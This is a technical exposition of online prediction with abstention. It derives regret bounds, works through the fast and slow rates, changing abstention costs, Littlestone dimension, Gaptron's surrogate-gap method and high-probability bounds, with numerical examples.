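The problem does not arise with random data, because independent draws do not depend on the learner's predictions. For example, the algorithm of Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy is deterministic and still has a fast rate.

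### Experts that cannot abstain

The regret used so far compares a learner that may abstain with experts that may not. If even one expert may abstain at the same cost, the slow rate returns. There does not seem to be a published proof of this, but it follows from a short derivation.

Suppose one expert always predicts 1 and another always abstains, for any abstention cost c between 0 and ½. The environment draws the labels independently, and each is 0 with probability c. Predicting 1 and abstaining then both have an expected loss of c, while predicting 0 has a higher expected loss of 1 − c. Every learner therefore has an expected loss of at least cT over T rounds.

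The abstaining expert's loss is exactly cT. The other expert's loss also averages cT, but it varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)T). When it is below average, the predicting expert is the better one, and when it is above average, the abstaining expert is. For large T, the loss of the better expert is on average about

√(c(1 − c)T/(2π))

below cT, where π is now the usual constant, 3.14. At c = 0.49 this is about 20 mistakes over 10,000 rounds and 200 over a million. A learner can still achieve the slow rate by treating abstention as a third possible answer and following an expert drawn at random according to the weights, so regret of order √T is the best possible here.

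Lowering the abstention cost hardly helps. At c = 0.1, the regret after 10,000 rounds is still about 12 mistakes, while the fast bound for two experts that always answer is less than half a mistake.

The two games differ in where the experts tie in expected loss. Two constant experts with opposite answers tie when the label is a fair coin flip, and abstaining then has lower expected loss than either answer. An expert that predicts 1 ties with one that abstains when the label is 1 with probability 1 − c. This probability is at the edge of the band where Chow's rule abstains, and the learner has no option there with lower expected loss than following either expert.

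The same difficulty arises in research on random data. *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (2017) studies classifiers that may abstain and proves a faster rate under a low-noise condition at a threshold. For two labels, this condition reduces to one that Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp introduced in 2008, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 1 − c to c, again the edge of Chow's band.

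The fast bound also does not limit regret against always abstaining. In the fair-coin game with two constant experts and c = 0.49, the fast-rate learner from the previous section loses about 499,470 on average over a million rounds. Always abstaining would lose only 490,000, so the regret against that rule is about 9,500 and grows in proportion to T.

The closest published result, in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), measures success differently. The paper compares the learner with the classifier that abstains least often among those in a class that make no mistakes. It counts mistakes and abstentions separately instead of giving abstention a fixed cost. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, the learner makes at most T^μ mistakes and abstains about T^(1−μ) more times than that classifier, up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves that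 this dependence on T is the best possible. At μ = ½ both numbers are of order √T, and any other choice makes one of them larger. This result is only partly comparable with the two-expert derivation, because the learner sees the correct label only when it abstains, and the missing labels may cause some of the difficulty.

The derivation assumes that the learner sees every label, so it also applies to harder games in which some labels stay hidden. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) lets experts abstain and has a √T rate, which therefore cannot be improved to a fast one.

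*Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (2021) keeps the original asymmetry in a related problem, where the learner chooses a point in a ball instead of a label and its loss is linear in that point. Choosing the centre always gives zero loss, much as a coin toss always gives an expected loss of one half in the game with labels. Abstaining gives a slightly negative loss, so it is again strictly better than this safe choice, and the benchmark is a fixed point that never abstains.

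### More than two labels

A fast rate requires an abstention cost below one half, however many possible labels there are. This limit does not rise with the error probability of a blind guess, which is 1 − 1/K for K labels, or 0.9 for ten.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy extend their algorithm to K labels by computing a vote share for each label. Let p* be the largest of these shares. The learner abstains with probability

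min(1, 2(1 − p*))

and otherwise predicts the label with the largest share. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it abstains with probability 0.4. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it always abstains, because no label has more than half of the weight. The weights change in the same way as before, and the theorem gives the same bound as for two labels, (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)), however large K is. This constant again needs a small correction to the abstention probability, which becomes m(1 − p*)/c, or 1 if that is smaller.

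The proof again compares the learner's expected loss with the mix loss at r, the share of the weight on wrong experts:

- If no label has more than half of the weight, the learner abstains and loses c. At least half of the weight is then on wrong experts, so the mix loss is at least m(½), which is no less than c.
- If the leading label has more than half of the weight and is correct, r is 1 − p*, and the calculation is the same as for two labels.
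- If the leading label has more than half of the weight and is wrong, r is at least p*. It can be larger than p*, because experts that chose a third label may be wrong too. This raises the mix loss without changing the learner's loss, so the comparison becomes easier.

The limit on the abstention cost cannot be higher than one half because the experts and the environment may use only two of the K labels. Suppose there are ten labels, but the experts predict only the first two and the environment chooses between those two by a fair coin flip. A learner that guesses between them has an expected loss of 0.5. Abstaining at a cost of 0.6 is worse, so the option to abstain cannot improve on the slow rate of the ordinary game.

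Guessing uniformly at random among all K labels can produce a fast rate without abstention if the benchmark is scored by a loss that can exceed its number of mistakes. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* scores the learner by its number of mistakes and the benchmark by a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is never smaller than the number of mistakes. For example, the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms is at least 1 whenever the correct label receives a probability of ½ or less, while a random guess has an expected loss of only 1 − 1/K. This difference can offset the extra loss incurred while learning, but the resulting guarantee is weaker because the benchmark's surrogate loss may be much larger than its number of mistakes.

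## Changing prices, infinite classes and linear predictors

The bound (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)) assumes that the abstention cost is fixed and known and that the set of experts is finite. In practice the cost may change, for example with the workload of the people who take the referred cases, and the learner may misjudge it. Many sets of prediction rules are infinite, which makes log N infinite. The fast rate still holds when costs change, as long as few are close to one half. It also extends to some infinite sets of rules, with an extra factor of log T, but linear predictors need a different benchmark.

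### Costs that change from round to round

Let c_t be the cost of abstaining in round t, and suppose that it never exceeds ½. Neu and Zhivotovskiy keep their algorithm and a fixed learning rate η, and they divide the rounds by cost. In a cheap round, η is low enough for c_t, so the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss, as before. In an expensive round, abstaining is still no worse than guessing. The expected loss is then at most that of the ordinary forecaster, which exceeds the mix loss by no more than η/8. Therefore

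R_T ≤ (log N)/η + (η/8) × (number of rounds with 2(1 − 2c_t) < η).

In a game with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, suppose abstention has a cost of 0.3 in 9,900 rounds and exactly ½ in the other 100. With η = 0.8, only the 100 rounds at cost ½ add to the bound, which is 8.6 + 10, or about 19 mistakes. The slow-rate bound for the same game is 186. A learner that set η for the highest cost would get no fast rate, because 2(1 − 2c) is zero at c = ½.

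The published bound needs the same small correction as the theorem for a fixed cost. If the learner sees c_t before it decides, it can use the corrected abstention probability m(s)/c_t in the low-cost rounds. If it sees c_t only after deciding, it can keep the simple probability 2·min(p, 1 − p), but every round with (1 − 2c_t)/(1 − c_t) < η counts as high-cost. In the example, this lowers the best learning rate to 0.57 and leaves the bound at about 19.

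Regret grows with the number of rounds in which abstaining is expensive, not with the length of the game. If abstaining costs ½ in k rounds and much less in the rest, the best η for large k gives a regret bound of √((k/2) log N), the slow-rate bound for a game of k rounds. With 1,000 expensive rounds in the example, the bound is 59 mistakes. For some sets of experts, no learner can improve on this order of growth, because the environment can make every expert right in the cheap rounds and decide the outcomes in the expensive ones by fair coin flips.

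Costs may also approach one half gradually. Neu and Zhivotovskiy describe this case with a condition modelled on Tsybakov's margin condition. There are constants β > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 such that, for every x > 0,

(share of rounds with ½ − c_t < x) ≤ β x^(α/(1−α)).

The number of expensive rounds is then at most βT(η/4)^(α/(1−α)), so the second term of the bound is of order T·η^(1/(1−α)). It equals the first term, (log N)/η, when η = ((log N)/T)^((1−α)/(2−α)), and the regret is of order

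(log N)^(1/(2−α)) · T^((1−α)/(2−α)).

At α = 0 this is the slow rate, and as α approaches 1 it approaches log N. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and ½, the condition holds with α = ½ and β = 2, and regret grows with the cube root of T. For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the best η is about 0.04 and the bound is about 270 mistakes, compared with 1,858 for the slow rate.

Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven's rate for random data has the same formula. Unlike their Bernstein condition, the condition on costs allows arbitrary labels, and whoever sets the costs can check whether it holds.

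The same proof works without abstention if the learner predicts a number and its loss is |y − ŷ|^q_t, with an exponent q_t between 1 and 2 that changes over time. Exponents near 1 have the same effect as abstention costs near ½. Neu and Zhivotovskiy present this as an answer to a question of Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, who asked whether curvature could produce rates between log N and √(T log N).

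### Adjusting the learning rate during the game

The best η depends on all the costs, including future ones. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's adaptive algorithm starts with η = 1 and lowers it only when it meets expensive rounds. It keeps a counter d that starts at 1, and after each round it does the following:

1. It observes c_t and adds 1 to d if η was too high for that cost.
2. It sets η to √((log N)/d), or to 1 if that is smaller.
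3. It recomputes every expert's weight from the expert's whole record, using the new η.

Let R* be the smallest value of the fixed-η bound over all η, which only a learner that knew every cost in advance could be sure of choosing. The published guarantee is

R_T ≤ (15/8)·R* + (5/4)√(log N).

One step of the proof reverses an inequality, but correcting it gives almost the same factor, 5/√7 (about 1.89). In the example with 100 expensive rounds, the guarantee is about 40 mistakes, roughly twice the 19 for a learner with perfect foresight.

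The paper is inconsistent about when η is too high. Its text and proof use the threshold 2(1 − 2c_t), but its pseudocode uses 1 − 2c_t. The simple abstention probability requires a limit between the two, (1 − 2c_t)/(1 − c_t), and the proof works with that limit if R* uses it too.

### When the learner misjudges the cost

If the learner is tuned for too low an abstention cost, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose it uses η = 0.8, based on an assumed cost of 0.3, but the true cost is 0.45. There are two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and the labels alternate between 0 and 1.

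In the first round the experts are tied, so the learner abstains and loses 0.45. The expert that was right now has 69% of the weight. The next label goes against that expert, so r = 0.69 and the learner's expected loss is

0.69 − (1 − 0.9) × 0.31 = 0.659.

The experts are then tied again and the cycle repeats. Every two rounds, the learner loses 1.109 and each expert loses 1, so the regret grows by about 0.05 a round. After 10,000 rounds the regret is about 545, far above the slow-rate bound of 59 for two experts.

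The learner reacts too strongly to a lead of a single mistake, and abstaining saves too little to make up for it. With η = 0.2, the published setting for an abstention cost of 0.45, the leading expert would have only 55% of the weight after its first success, and the learner's loss would be about 0.02 a round lower than either expert's. If the cost were 0.3, even η = 0.8 would leave the learner ahead on these labels, by about 0.07 a round.

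Overestimating the cost is much less harmful. A learner that sets η = 0.2 when the true cost is 0.3 still has an expected loss below the mix loss in every round, because its learning rate is lower than necessary. With 1,000 experts, its bound is 35 mistakes instead of the 12 possible with η = 0.57, but the bound still does not depend on T. A learner that knows only a range for the cost should therefore use the upper end, if that is below one half.

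The AdaHedge learner described earlier, from *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification*, avoids the problem because it never uses the cost. Its learning rate depends only on the experts' predictions and the labels, so unlike the adaptive algorithm, it does not need to observe c_t even after the round. In the alternating example, with a true cost of 0.45, the bound is about 10 mistakes for a game of any length.

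The paper states its constant bound in terms of the highest cost in any round, so a single round at ½ would make that bound infinite. It leaves a bound for changing costs to the reader as an exercise. The proof for a fixed cost needs only one change. For every η > 0, the term 2√(V log N) in AdaHedge's regret is at most (log N)/η + ηV, where V is again the sum of r(1 − r) over all rounds. The saving in round t is at least (1 − 2c_t)·r(1 − r), and r(1 − r) is at most ¼, so subtracting the savings gives

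R_T ≤ (log N)/η + (η/4) × (number of rounds with 1 − 2c_t < η) + (4/3) log N + 2.

Here η is used only in the analysis, and the bound holds for all values of η at once, so the learner doesn't have to choose one. In the example with 100 expensive rounds, η = 0.4 gives a bound of 38 mistakes, about the same as for the adaptive algorithm. The experts may also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The proof still works because, for a given average prediction, probabilities vary no more across experts than zeros and ones would.

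### Infinite sets of rules

The Littlestone dimension distinguishes infinite sets of rules that are easy to learn online from those that are impossible to learn. It measures how many times an environment can contradict a learner while some rule in the set still fits every label.

Suppose there are three cases, numbered 1 to 3, and four rules. The rule with threshold θ predicts 1 for every case numbered θ or higher, where θ is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The environment first presents case 2. If it gives the label 0, it presents case 3 next, and if it gives the label 1, it presents case 1. These choices form a mistake tree of depth two, and each path through the tree fits one of the rules:

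| First case and label | Second case and label | Rule that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| Case 2, label 0 | Case 3, label 0 | θ = 4 |
| Case 2, label 0 | Case 3, label 1 | θ = 3 |
| Case 2, label 1 | Case 1, label 0 | θ = 2 |
| Case 2, label 1 | Case 1, label 1 | θ = 1 |

If the learner must answer and does not randomize, the environment can make both of its predictions wrong while one of the rules makes no mistake. The Littlestone dimension L of a set of rules is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path fits some rule in the set. Here L is 2, because a tree of depth three has eight paths and needs eight different rules, more than this set has. In general, N rules have a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N.

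An infinite set of rules can have a small Littlestone dimension. For example, with an unlimited stock of machines, each rule might predict 1 (faulty) for at most one machine and 0 for all others. Once the environment labels one machine 1, only one rule still fits, so L is 1.

If a threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite. The environment can always present the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold may still lie, and either label leaves half of that interval. If it labels each midpoint by a fair coin flip, every learner has an expected loss of at least c per round. Some threshold still fits all the labels, so the expected regret is at least cT and the option to abstain does not help much. The same set has a VC dimension of only 1, so online prediction can be much harder than learning from random data.

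When L is finite, a 2009 lemma by Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz reduces the infinite set to a finite one. It relies on an algorithm by Littlestone for games in which some rule is always right. For each possible label of the new case, the algorithm considers the rules that fit that label and all earlier labels, then predicts the label whose rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, so the algorithm makes at most L mistakes.

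For every choice of at most L rounds out of T, the reduction creates one expert. The expert runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its prediction in the chosen rounds, and it treats its own answers as the correct labels. Now take any rule in the infinite set. If the labels were that rule's answers, Littlestone's algorithm would make at most L mistakes. The expert that reverses exactly those predictions gives the same answers as the rule throughout the game. The number of experts is therefore

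N = C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, L) ≤ (eT/L)^L,

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of T and T is at least L. Substituting this into the bound for finite sets gives

R_T ≤ L·log(eT/L)/(2(1 − 2c)).

For the machines, with L = 1 and c = 0.49, the bound is 255 mistakes after 10,000 rounds and 370 after a million. The corresponding slow-rate bounds are 226 and 2,722, so of these two cases the fast-rate bound is lower only after a million rounds. The result shows what is possible in principle, but the method is impractical because with L = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the learner would have to keep weights for about 8 × 10^17 experts.

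### Why the log T factor is sometimes necessary

Neu and Zhivotovskiy do not say whether a better algorithm could remove the log T factor, and there does not seem to be a published answer. A short derivation shows that the factor is necessary for some sets of rules.

In the machine example, suppose a label of 1 means that a machine failed a test, and the environment draws each label independently with failure probability c. Predicting 0 and abstaining both have an expected loss of c, and predicting 1 is worse, so every learner has an expected loss of at least cT. The rule that names no machine also loses cT on average. A rule that names one machine has a lower loss than that rule if the machine fails more tests than it passes, and among many machines a few will do so by chance.

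At c = 0.49, the environment can spread a million rounds over 333 machines and test each about 3,000 times. A typical machine passes 60 more tests than it fails, but the one with the worst results fails, on average, about 100 more than it passes. The expected regret is therefore at least about 100 mistakes. With a hundred million rounds, 12,500 machines and 8,000 tests of each, the expected regret is at least about 190 mistakes.

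More generally, the probability that a machine has g more failures than passes is at most (c/(1 − c))^g, and with a suitable number of tests it comes close to that. Among M machines, the largest excess of failures is therefore about (log M)/log((1 − c)/c). For a fixed c, each machine needs only on the order of log M tests, so M can grow almost as fast as T. The regret then grows like

(log T)/log((1 − c)/c).

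The improved upper bound from the proof of the fast rate, (log N)/log((1 − c)/c) with N = T + 1, has the same leading term, so for these rules even the constant is right when T is large. If each rule can specify up to L machines, the environment can divide the machines into L groups, and the regrets from the groups add up. Other sets of rules, including every finite one, avoid the log T factor.

### Linear predictors and a different benchmark

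A linear predictor takes a vector x of numbers describing each case and has a separate list of weights for each of K labels. A label's score is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by the corresponding weight, and the predictor chooses the label with the highest score. Linear predictors include thresholds on a line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite, and no learner can guarantee small regret relative to the number of mistakes the best linear predictor makes.

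*Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* therefore analyses its main algorithm, Gaptron, by measuring the linear predictor U with a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of its number of mistakes. To compute the logistic loss, one exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The loss is −log₂ of the correct label's probability, so it is positive even when the prediction is right.

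The idea came from the abstention result, but Gaptron has no option to abstain and makes a random guess instead. It starts with all weights at zero, and a round goes as follows:

1. The learner computes the probability of each label from its current weights. Let p* be the largest of them.
2. If p* is at least ½, the learner predicts the most probable label with probability p* and otherwise guesses uniformly among all K labels. If p* is below ½, it always guesses.
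3. The environment reveals the correct label, and the learner moves its weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the logistic loss.

Let X be the largest possible length of the vector x, and let ‖U‖² be the sum of the squares of all the weights in U. For every linear predictor U, the expected number of mistakes is at most

(total logistic loss of U) + K·X²·‖U‖²/ln 2.

The second term doesn't depend on T or on the number of entries in x.

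The proof has the same structure as the one for AdaHedge, but the gap between mistakes and logistic loss replaces the saving from abstention. With the step size ln 2/(2KX²), the extra loss from learning in each round is at most 1/(2K) of the learner's logistic loss. So it is enough that the probability of a mistake is at most 1 − 1/(2K) times the logistic loss. If p* is below ½, the logistic loss is above 1 and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, so the condition holds. With two labels and p* = 0.8, the learner errs with probability 0.1 if the more likely label is correct and 0.9 if it is not. The corresponding logistic losses are 0.32 and 2.32, and three quarters of each is more than the probability of a mistake.

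How much weaker this benchmark is depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose that x is always 1 and that one of two labels is correct in 90% of 10,000 rounds, at random. A predictor that always chooses this label makes about 1,000 mistakes. But the lowest logistic loss that any linear predictor can expect is 0.469 per round, or 4,690 in total, so Gaptron's guarantee allows nearly 4,700 mistakes. Gaptron would make about 1,400, because it settles near p* = 0.9 and still guesses in a tenth of the rounds. That is about 400 more than the predictor that always chooses the same label, and this difference grows in proportion to T, although Gaptron's regret against the logistic loss stays bounded. The guarantee is most useful when some linear predictor is both accurate and confident on nearly every case.

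Gaptron also has versions for the hinge loss, which is zero only if the correct label's score leads by a sufficient margin. The classical alternative is the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that changes its weights after mistakes. If S is the total hinge loss of U, the perceptron makes at most

S + X²‖U‖² + 2X‖U‖√(2S)

mistakes. Gaptron replaces the last two terms with K²X²‖U‖²/(2(K − 1)). With X‖U‖ = 5 and S = 1,000, the perceptron's extra terms come to 472 for any number of labels. Gaptron's term is 50 with two labels but about 1,260 with a hundred. When some predictor has no hinge loss at all, the perceptron has the better guarantee for every K.

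### Later work on the surrogate gap

The factor K in Gaptron's bound arises because a uniform guess among many labels is almost always wrong. Its chance of error is only about 1/K below a logistic loss of 1, so the step size must be correspondingly small. Sakaue, Bao and colleagues (2024) remove this factor in *Online Structured Prediction with Fenchel–Young Losses and Improved Surrogate Regret* by drawing the random label from the learner's own probabilities. The chance of a mistake is then at most ln 2, or 69%, of the logistic loss. Their general formula gives an extra term of about 2.4·X²‖U‖², compared with 14.4·X²‖U‖² for Gaptron with ten labels. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors in K.

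The improvement depends on the surrogate loss. According to the 2024 paper, *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* (van der Hoeven, Fusco and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) had already proved a lower bound proportional to K for the smooth hinge loss, a variant of the hinge loss without its corner.

Sakaue, Bao and colleagues also extend the method to structured outputs, such as rankings or sets of labels. Their learner averages the possible outputs, weighted by its probabilities, and finds the output nearest to that average. It predicts this output with a probability that is high when the distance is small. The rest of the time, it draws an output at random from a distribution whose mean is the average. With two labels, it makes a random draw with probability 2·min(p, 1 − p), where p is now the probability of label 1. This equals the abstention probability in Neu and Zhivotovskiy's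 algorithm.

Always predicting the nearest output fails when the learner is undecided. If the correct label has probability just below ½, the learner makes a mistake, which counts as a loss of 1. The logistic loss is barely above 1, so the difference can offset almost none of the extra loss incurred while learning. Always drawing the prediction at random works for the logistic loss, but not for surrogate losses that shrink with the square of the error probability. If the wrong label has probability 0.1, such a loss may be of order 0.01, while a random draw is wrong with probability 0.1. The mixture of the two rules draws at random only with probability 0.2, so it is wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

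In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, the learner chooses a point in a ball, and each abstention also adds to a separate query cost, which limits how much the learner may abstain. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) applies the surrogate-gap method to games where the learner gets less information or gets it late.

All these bounds compare the learner with one fixed predictor, which is a poor benchmark if the right answers change. In an example from Sakaue, Bao and Cao (2025), *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses*, a linear predictor separates the two labels perfectly until every label flips halfway through the game. Any fixed predictor then has a surrogate loss proportional to T, so bounded regret against it guarantees very little.

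Their bound allows the benchmark to change as well. For any sequence of linear predictors U_1, …, U_T, the learner's expected loss is at most

F_T + O(1 + P_T),

where F_T is the total surrogate loss of the sequence and P_T adds up the distances between successive predictors. In the example, the benchmark can switch once, to the opposite weights. With a suitable surrogate loss F_T is then zero and P_T is a constant, so the learner makes a bounded number of mistakes even though the labels flip. A lower bound in the same paper shows that the dependence on F_T and P_T is the best possible.

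## How often the learner abstains, and how far chance can move its loss

The bounds so far limit the learner's total loss, but not directly the number of abstentions. They also hold only on average over the learner's coin flips, so the loss in a single game can exceed them. Lowering the learning rate fixes both problems by leaving part of the saving from abstention unused.

### One abstention cost, very different numbers of abstentions

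Neu and Zhivotovskiy write that with a cost only marginally below one half, a learner that wants small regret has no reason to abstain too often. That is true only if some expert is accurate. Take the two constant experts again, with c = 0.49 and η = 0.04, and let the game run for a million rounds:

| Labels | Expected abstentions | Learner's loss compared with the better expert's |
|---|---|---|
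| Always 1 | 35 | 17 higher |
| Fair coin flips | about 53,000 | about 130 lower on average |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | about 990,000 | about 4,900 lower |

If the label is always 1, the expert that predicts 0 soon loses its weight and the learner stops abstaining. If the labels alternate, the experts' mistake counts never differ by more than one, so the learner abstains with probability at least 98% in every round and answers in only about 1% of rounds. Its loss is lower than either expert's because each expert is wrong half the time and an abstention adds only 0.49 to the loss.

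The abstention cost does give a limit that depends on the best expert. If A is the expected number of abstentions, the learner's expected loss is at least cA. It is also at most the best expert's mistakes plus the regret bound, so

A ≤ (mistakes of the best expert + regret bound)/c.

With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, the regret bound is 173. If the best expert is wrong in 5% of 10,000 rounds, the learner abstains at most about 1,370 times on average. If the best expert is wrong half the time, the bound on abstentions exceeds the 10,000 rounds played, so it is uninformative.

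### Many abstentions mean the learner is ahead

A second limit applies whenever the learner fails to beat the best expert, regardless of how accurate the experts are. It follows from the fast-rate theorem in a few lines.

Tune the learner for a cost higher than the real one, namely

c′ = (c + ½)/2,

the midpoint between c and one half. Since 1 − 2c′ is half of 1 − 2c, the learning rate 2(1 − 2c′) is now 1 − 2c instead of 2(1 − 2c). The learner abstains with probability m(s)/c′, or always if m(s) is greater than c′, where s is again the minority's share of the weight. If each abstention really cost c′, the theorem would limit the regret to

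(log N)/(2(1 − 2c′)) = (log N)/(1 − 2c).

But each abstention costs only c, which is (1 − 2c)/4 less. The real regret is therefore lower by that amount for every abstention:

R_T ≤ (log N)/(1 − 2c) − (1 − 2c)A/4.

The proof uses half of the saving from each abstention for hedging and subtracts the other half here. At the higher learning rate 2(1 − 2c), it uses the whole saving, so nothing is left to subtract.

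If the learner does not beat the best expert, its regret is at least zero, and the inequality gives

A ≤ 4(log N)/(1 − 2c)².

Each abstention beyond this limit puts the learner further ahead of the best expert. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, the limit is about 69,000, so a learner that abstains 200,000 times must finish at least 655 mistakes ahead. Setting c′ to the midpoint between c and one half gives the lowest limit on abstentions.

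The simpler abstention probability 2·min(p, 1 − p) also works, with the learning rate 2(1 − 2c)/(3 − 2c). It adds ½ log N to the regret bound, which raises the limit on abstentions by 1% at c = 0.49 and by 25% at c = 0.25.

The bound that van der Hoeven and colleagues prove for the AdaHedge learner also sets aside half of the saving. In full, it is

R_T ≤ 2(log N)/(1 − 2c) + (4/3) log N + 2 − (1 − 2c)A/4.

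Because of the larger leading term, the limit on abstentions roughly doubles. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use the inequality for other purposes and do not derive such a limit from it. For 1,000 experts the figures are:

| Abstention cost c | Regret bound, c known | Most abstentions without beating the best expert, c known | The same limit for AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 345 | 69,000 | 140,000 |
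| 0.4 | 35 | 690 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 110 | 310 |

None of these limits depends on T. They rise steeply as c approaches one half, since halving 1 − 2c quadruples the number of abstentions. A is the average number of abstentions, and the actual number has a standard deviation of at most √A, or about 260 when A is 69,000.

A learner that is ahead can use its lead to compete with a harder benchmark. For losses with curvature, van der Hoeven and colleagues restart their algorithm with equal weights whenever its regret is certain to be negative, and they note that their applications carry over to abstention. Here the learner would add up its abstention probabilities and restart when the sum reaches 4(log N)/(1 − 2c)². It has then done at least as well as every expert since the last restart, so only the final stretch can add to the regret. The total expected loss is at most

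(log N)/(1 − 2c) + the sum, over all stretches, of the best expert's mistakes in that stretch.

With 1,000 experts and c = 0.4, the benchmark can switch to a new best expert after about every 690 abstentions without increasing the bound.

### Why an average is not enough

Even if the expected regret is at most 173, the regret in a particular game can be much higher, because the learner may happen to answer when the majority is wrong and abstain when it is right. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove their bounds only for expected regret and list high-probability bounds as a possible improvement.

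The size of the chance variation depends on how often the learner abstains. In a round where it abstains with probability a, its loss is c with probability a. Otherwise the loss is 0 if the majority is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance is

c²·a(1 − a) if the majority is right, and (1 − c)²·a(1 − a) if it is wrong.

Both are at most (1 − c)²a. The variances over the whole game sum to at most (1 − c)²A, so the standard deviation of the total loss is at most (1 − c)√A. At c = 0.49 and a million abstentions, this limit is 510 mistakes, about three times the bound of 173. An argument that used only the average would have to allow for deviations of order √T in a long game and would lose the fast rate.

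The leftover saving prevents this because it grows in proportion to A, while the standard deviation grows only with √A. In the same example, the leftover saving is 5,000 mistakes. Chance matters most in games with fewer abstentions. A loss two standard deviations above average adds at most

2(1 − c)√A − (1 − 2c)A/4

to the regret bound. At c = 0.49 this expression is largest at about 10,400 abstentions, where the two standard deviations come to 104 mistakes and the leftover saving to 52. The net addition is therefore never more than 52 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

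### The high-probability bound

Van der Hoeven and colleagues make this argument exact for AdaHedge. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's actual loss exceeds the best expert's by at most an amount of order

(log N + log(1/δ))/(1 − 2c).

According to the paper, this is the first bound of its kind for online prediction with abstention. Lowering the failure probability δ loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on δ only through its logarithm.

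The proof uses Freedman's inequality, a standard result about sums of random deviations that average zero given everything that happened before. In this case the deviation in a round is the learner's actual loss minus its expected loss. For any number λ between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

total deviation ≤ 0.72·λ·(total variance) + (1/λ)·log(1/δ).

The total variance is at most (1 − c)²A. If λ is (1 − 2c)/(2.88(1 − c)²), the first term on the right is at most (1 − 2c)A/4, which is exactly the leftover saving. The two cancel, and only the second term remains. For the learner tuned to the midpoint c′, the actual regret is therefore at most

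(log N + 2.88(1 − c)² log(1/δ))/(1 − 2c)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, this is about 520 mistakes at 99% confidence, compared with 345 for the average. Each further factor of ten in confidence adds 86 mistakes. The environment may choose its labels after seeing the learner's earlier coin flips, since Freedman's inequality allows each round to depend on the past.

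The detailed theorem in the paper's appendix has two slips. It leaves out the best expert's loss, which the main text includes. It also multiplies log(1/δ) by 21/(8(1 − 2c)), but the choice of λ behind this factor uses twice the available saving. With the paper's own variance estimate, the factor should be 21/(4(1 − 2c)). The exact variance above gives 2.88(1 − c)²/(1 − 2c), which is smaller than the printed factor for every c above 0.05, so the order of the bound is correct. For AdaHedge with 1,000 experts, c = 0.49 and 99% confidence, the corrected bound is about 875 mistakes.

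Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate are sufficient here, although they fail in a similar problem. For the squared loss, van der Hoeven and colleagues want to subtract a term that measures how far the learner's predictions are from the best expert's. They construct a game with two constant experts in which exponential weights has small regret but gives nearly all the weight to the wrong expert for most of the game. Its predictions are far from the best expert's in at least half of the rounds, and its regret is not low enough to offset the subtracted term. With abstention, the term to subtract depends instead on the learner's own coin flips. When one side has nearly all the weight, the learner hardly ever abstains, whether or not that side is right, and chance has little effect on its loss.

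### Logarithmic regret with few abstentions

With alternating labels, the learner abstains far more often than necessary, because it is thousands of mistakes ahead of its benchmark and only has to match it. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* shows that regret can stay small in a game played on a ball, even if the learner must limit its abstentions.

The learner there chooses a point x, the environment then reveals a loss vector v, and the learner's loss is the inner product of the two. Both have length at most 1. If the learner abstains, its loss is −γ‖v‖², where γ > 0 is a known constant and ‖v‖ is the length of v, and its separate query cost is γ‖v‖². These sum to zero, so if they were counted together, abstaining would be no better than choosing the centre of the ball. In the game with labels, by contrast, c is the whole cost of an abstention and is already part of the regret.

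Let S be the sum of ‖v‖² over all rounds, which is at most T. The paper's algorithm guarantees

expected regret ≤ (78 + 38 log(1 + S))/γ and expected query cost ≤ 20√S.

If every loss vector has length 1, the learner abstains at most 20√T/γ times on average. With γ = 0.25 and a million rounds, that is at most 80,000 abstentions, or 8% of rounds. The regret bound is about 2,400, compared with 4,500 for the paper's version of the standard method without abstention.

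If the loss vectors largely cancel out, as random ones do, the best fixed point has a lead of only order √T, which order √T abstentions are enough to offset. If they mostly point the same way, the best fixed point soon becomes clear, and a learner that follows past results has only logarithmic regret without abstaining. Because the time of the change from the first case to the second isn't known in advance, the learner adjusts its abstention probability by gradient descent, under a cap that falls roughly like 10/(γ√t) in round t. This adds only a logarithmic amount of regret.

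The paper also proves that the learner cannot do as well with far fewer hints. A hint is a vector that points partly in the direction of v, and the learner can request one before it chooses x. A learner that requests far fewer than √T/γ hints has regret of order √T in the worst case, so the trade-off between hints and regret has a sharp threshold. Randomness is also essential, because a deterministic learner needs order T/log T hints to achieve logarithmic regret, even if every hint reveals v exactly.

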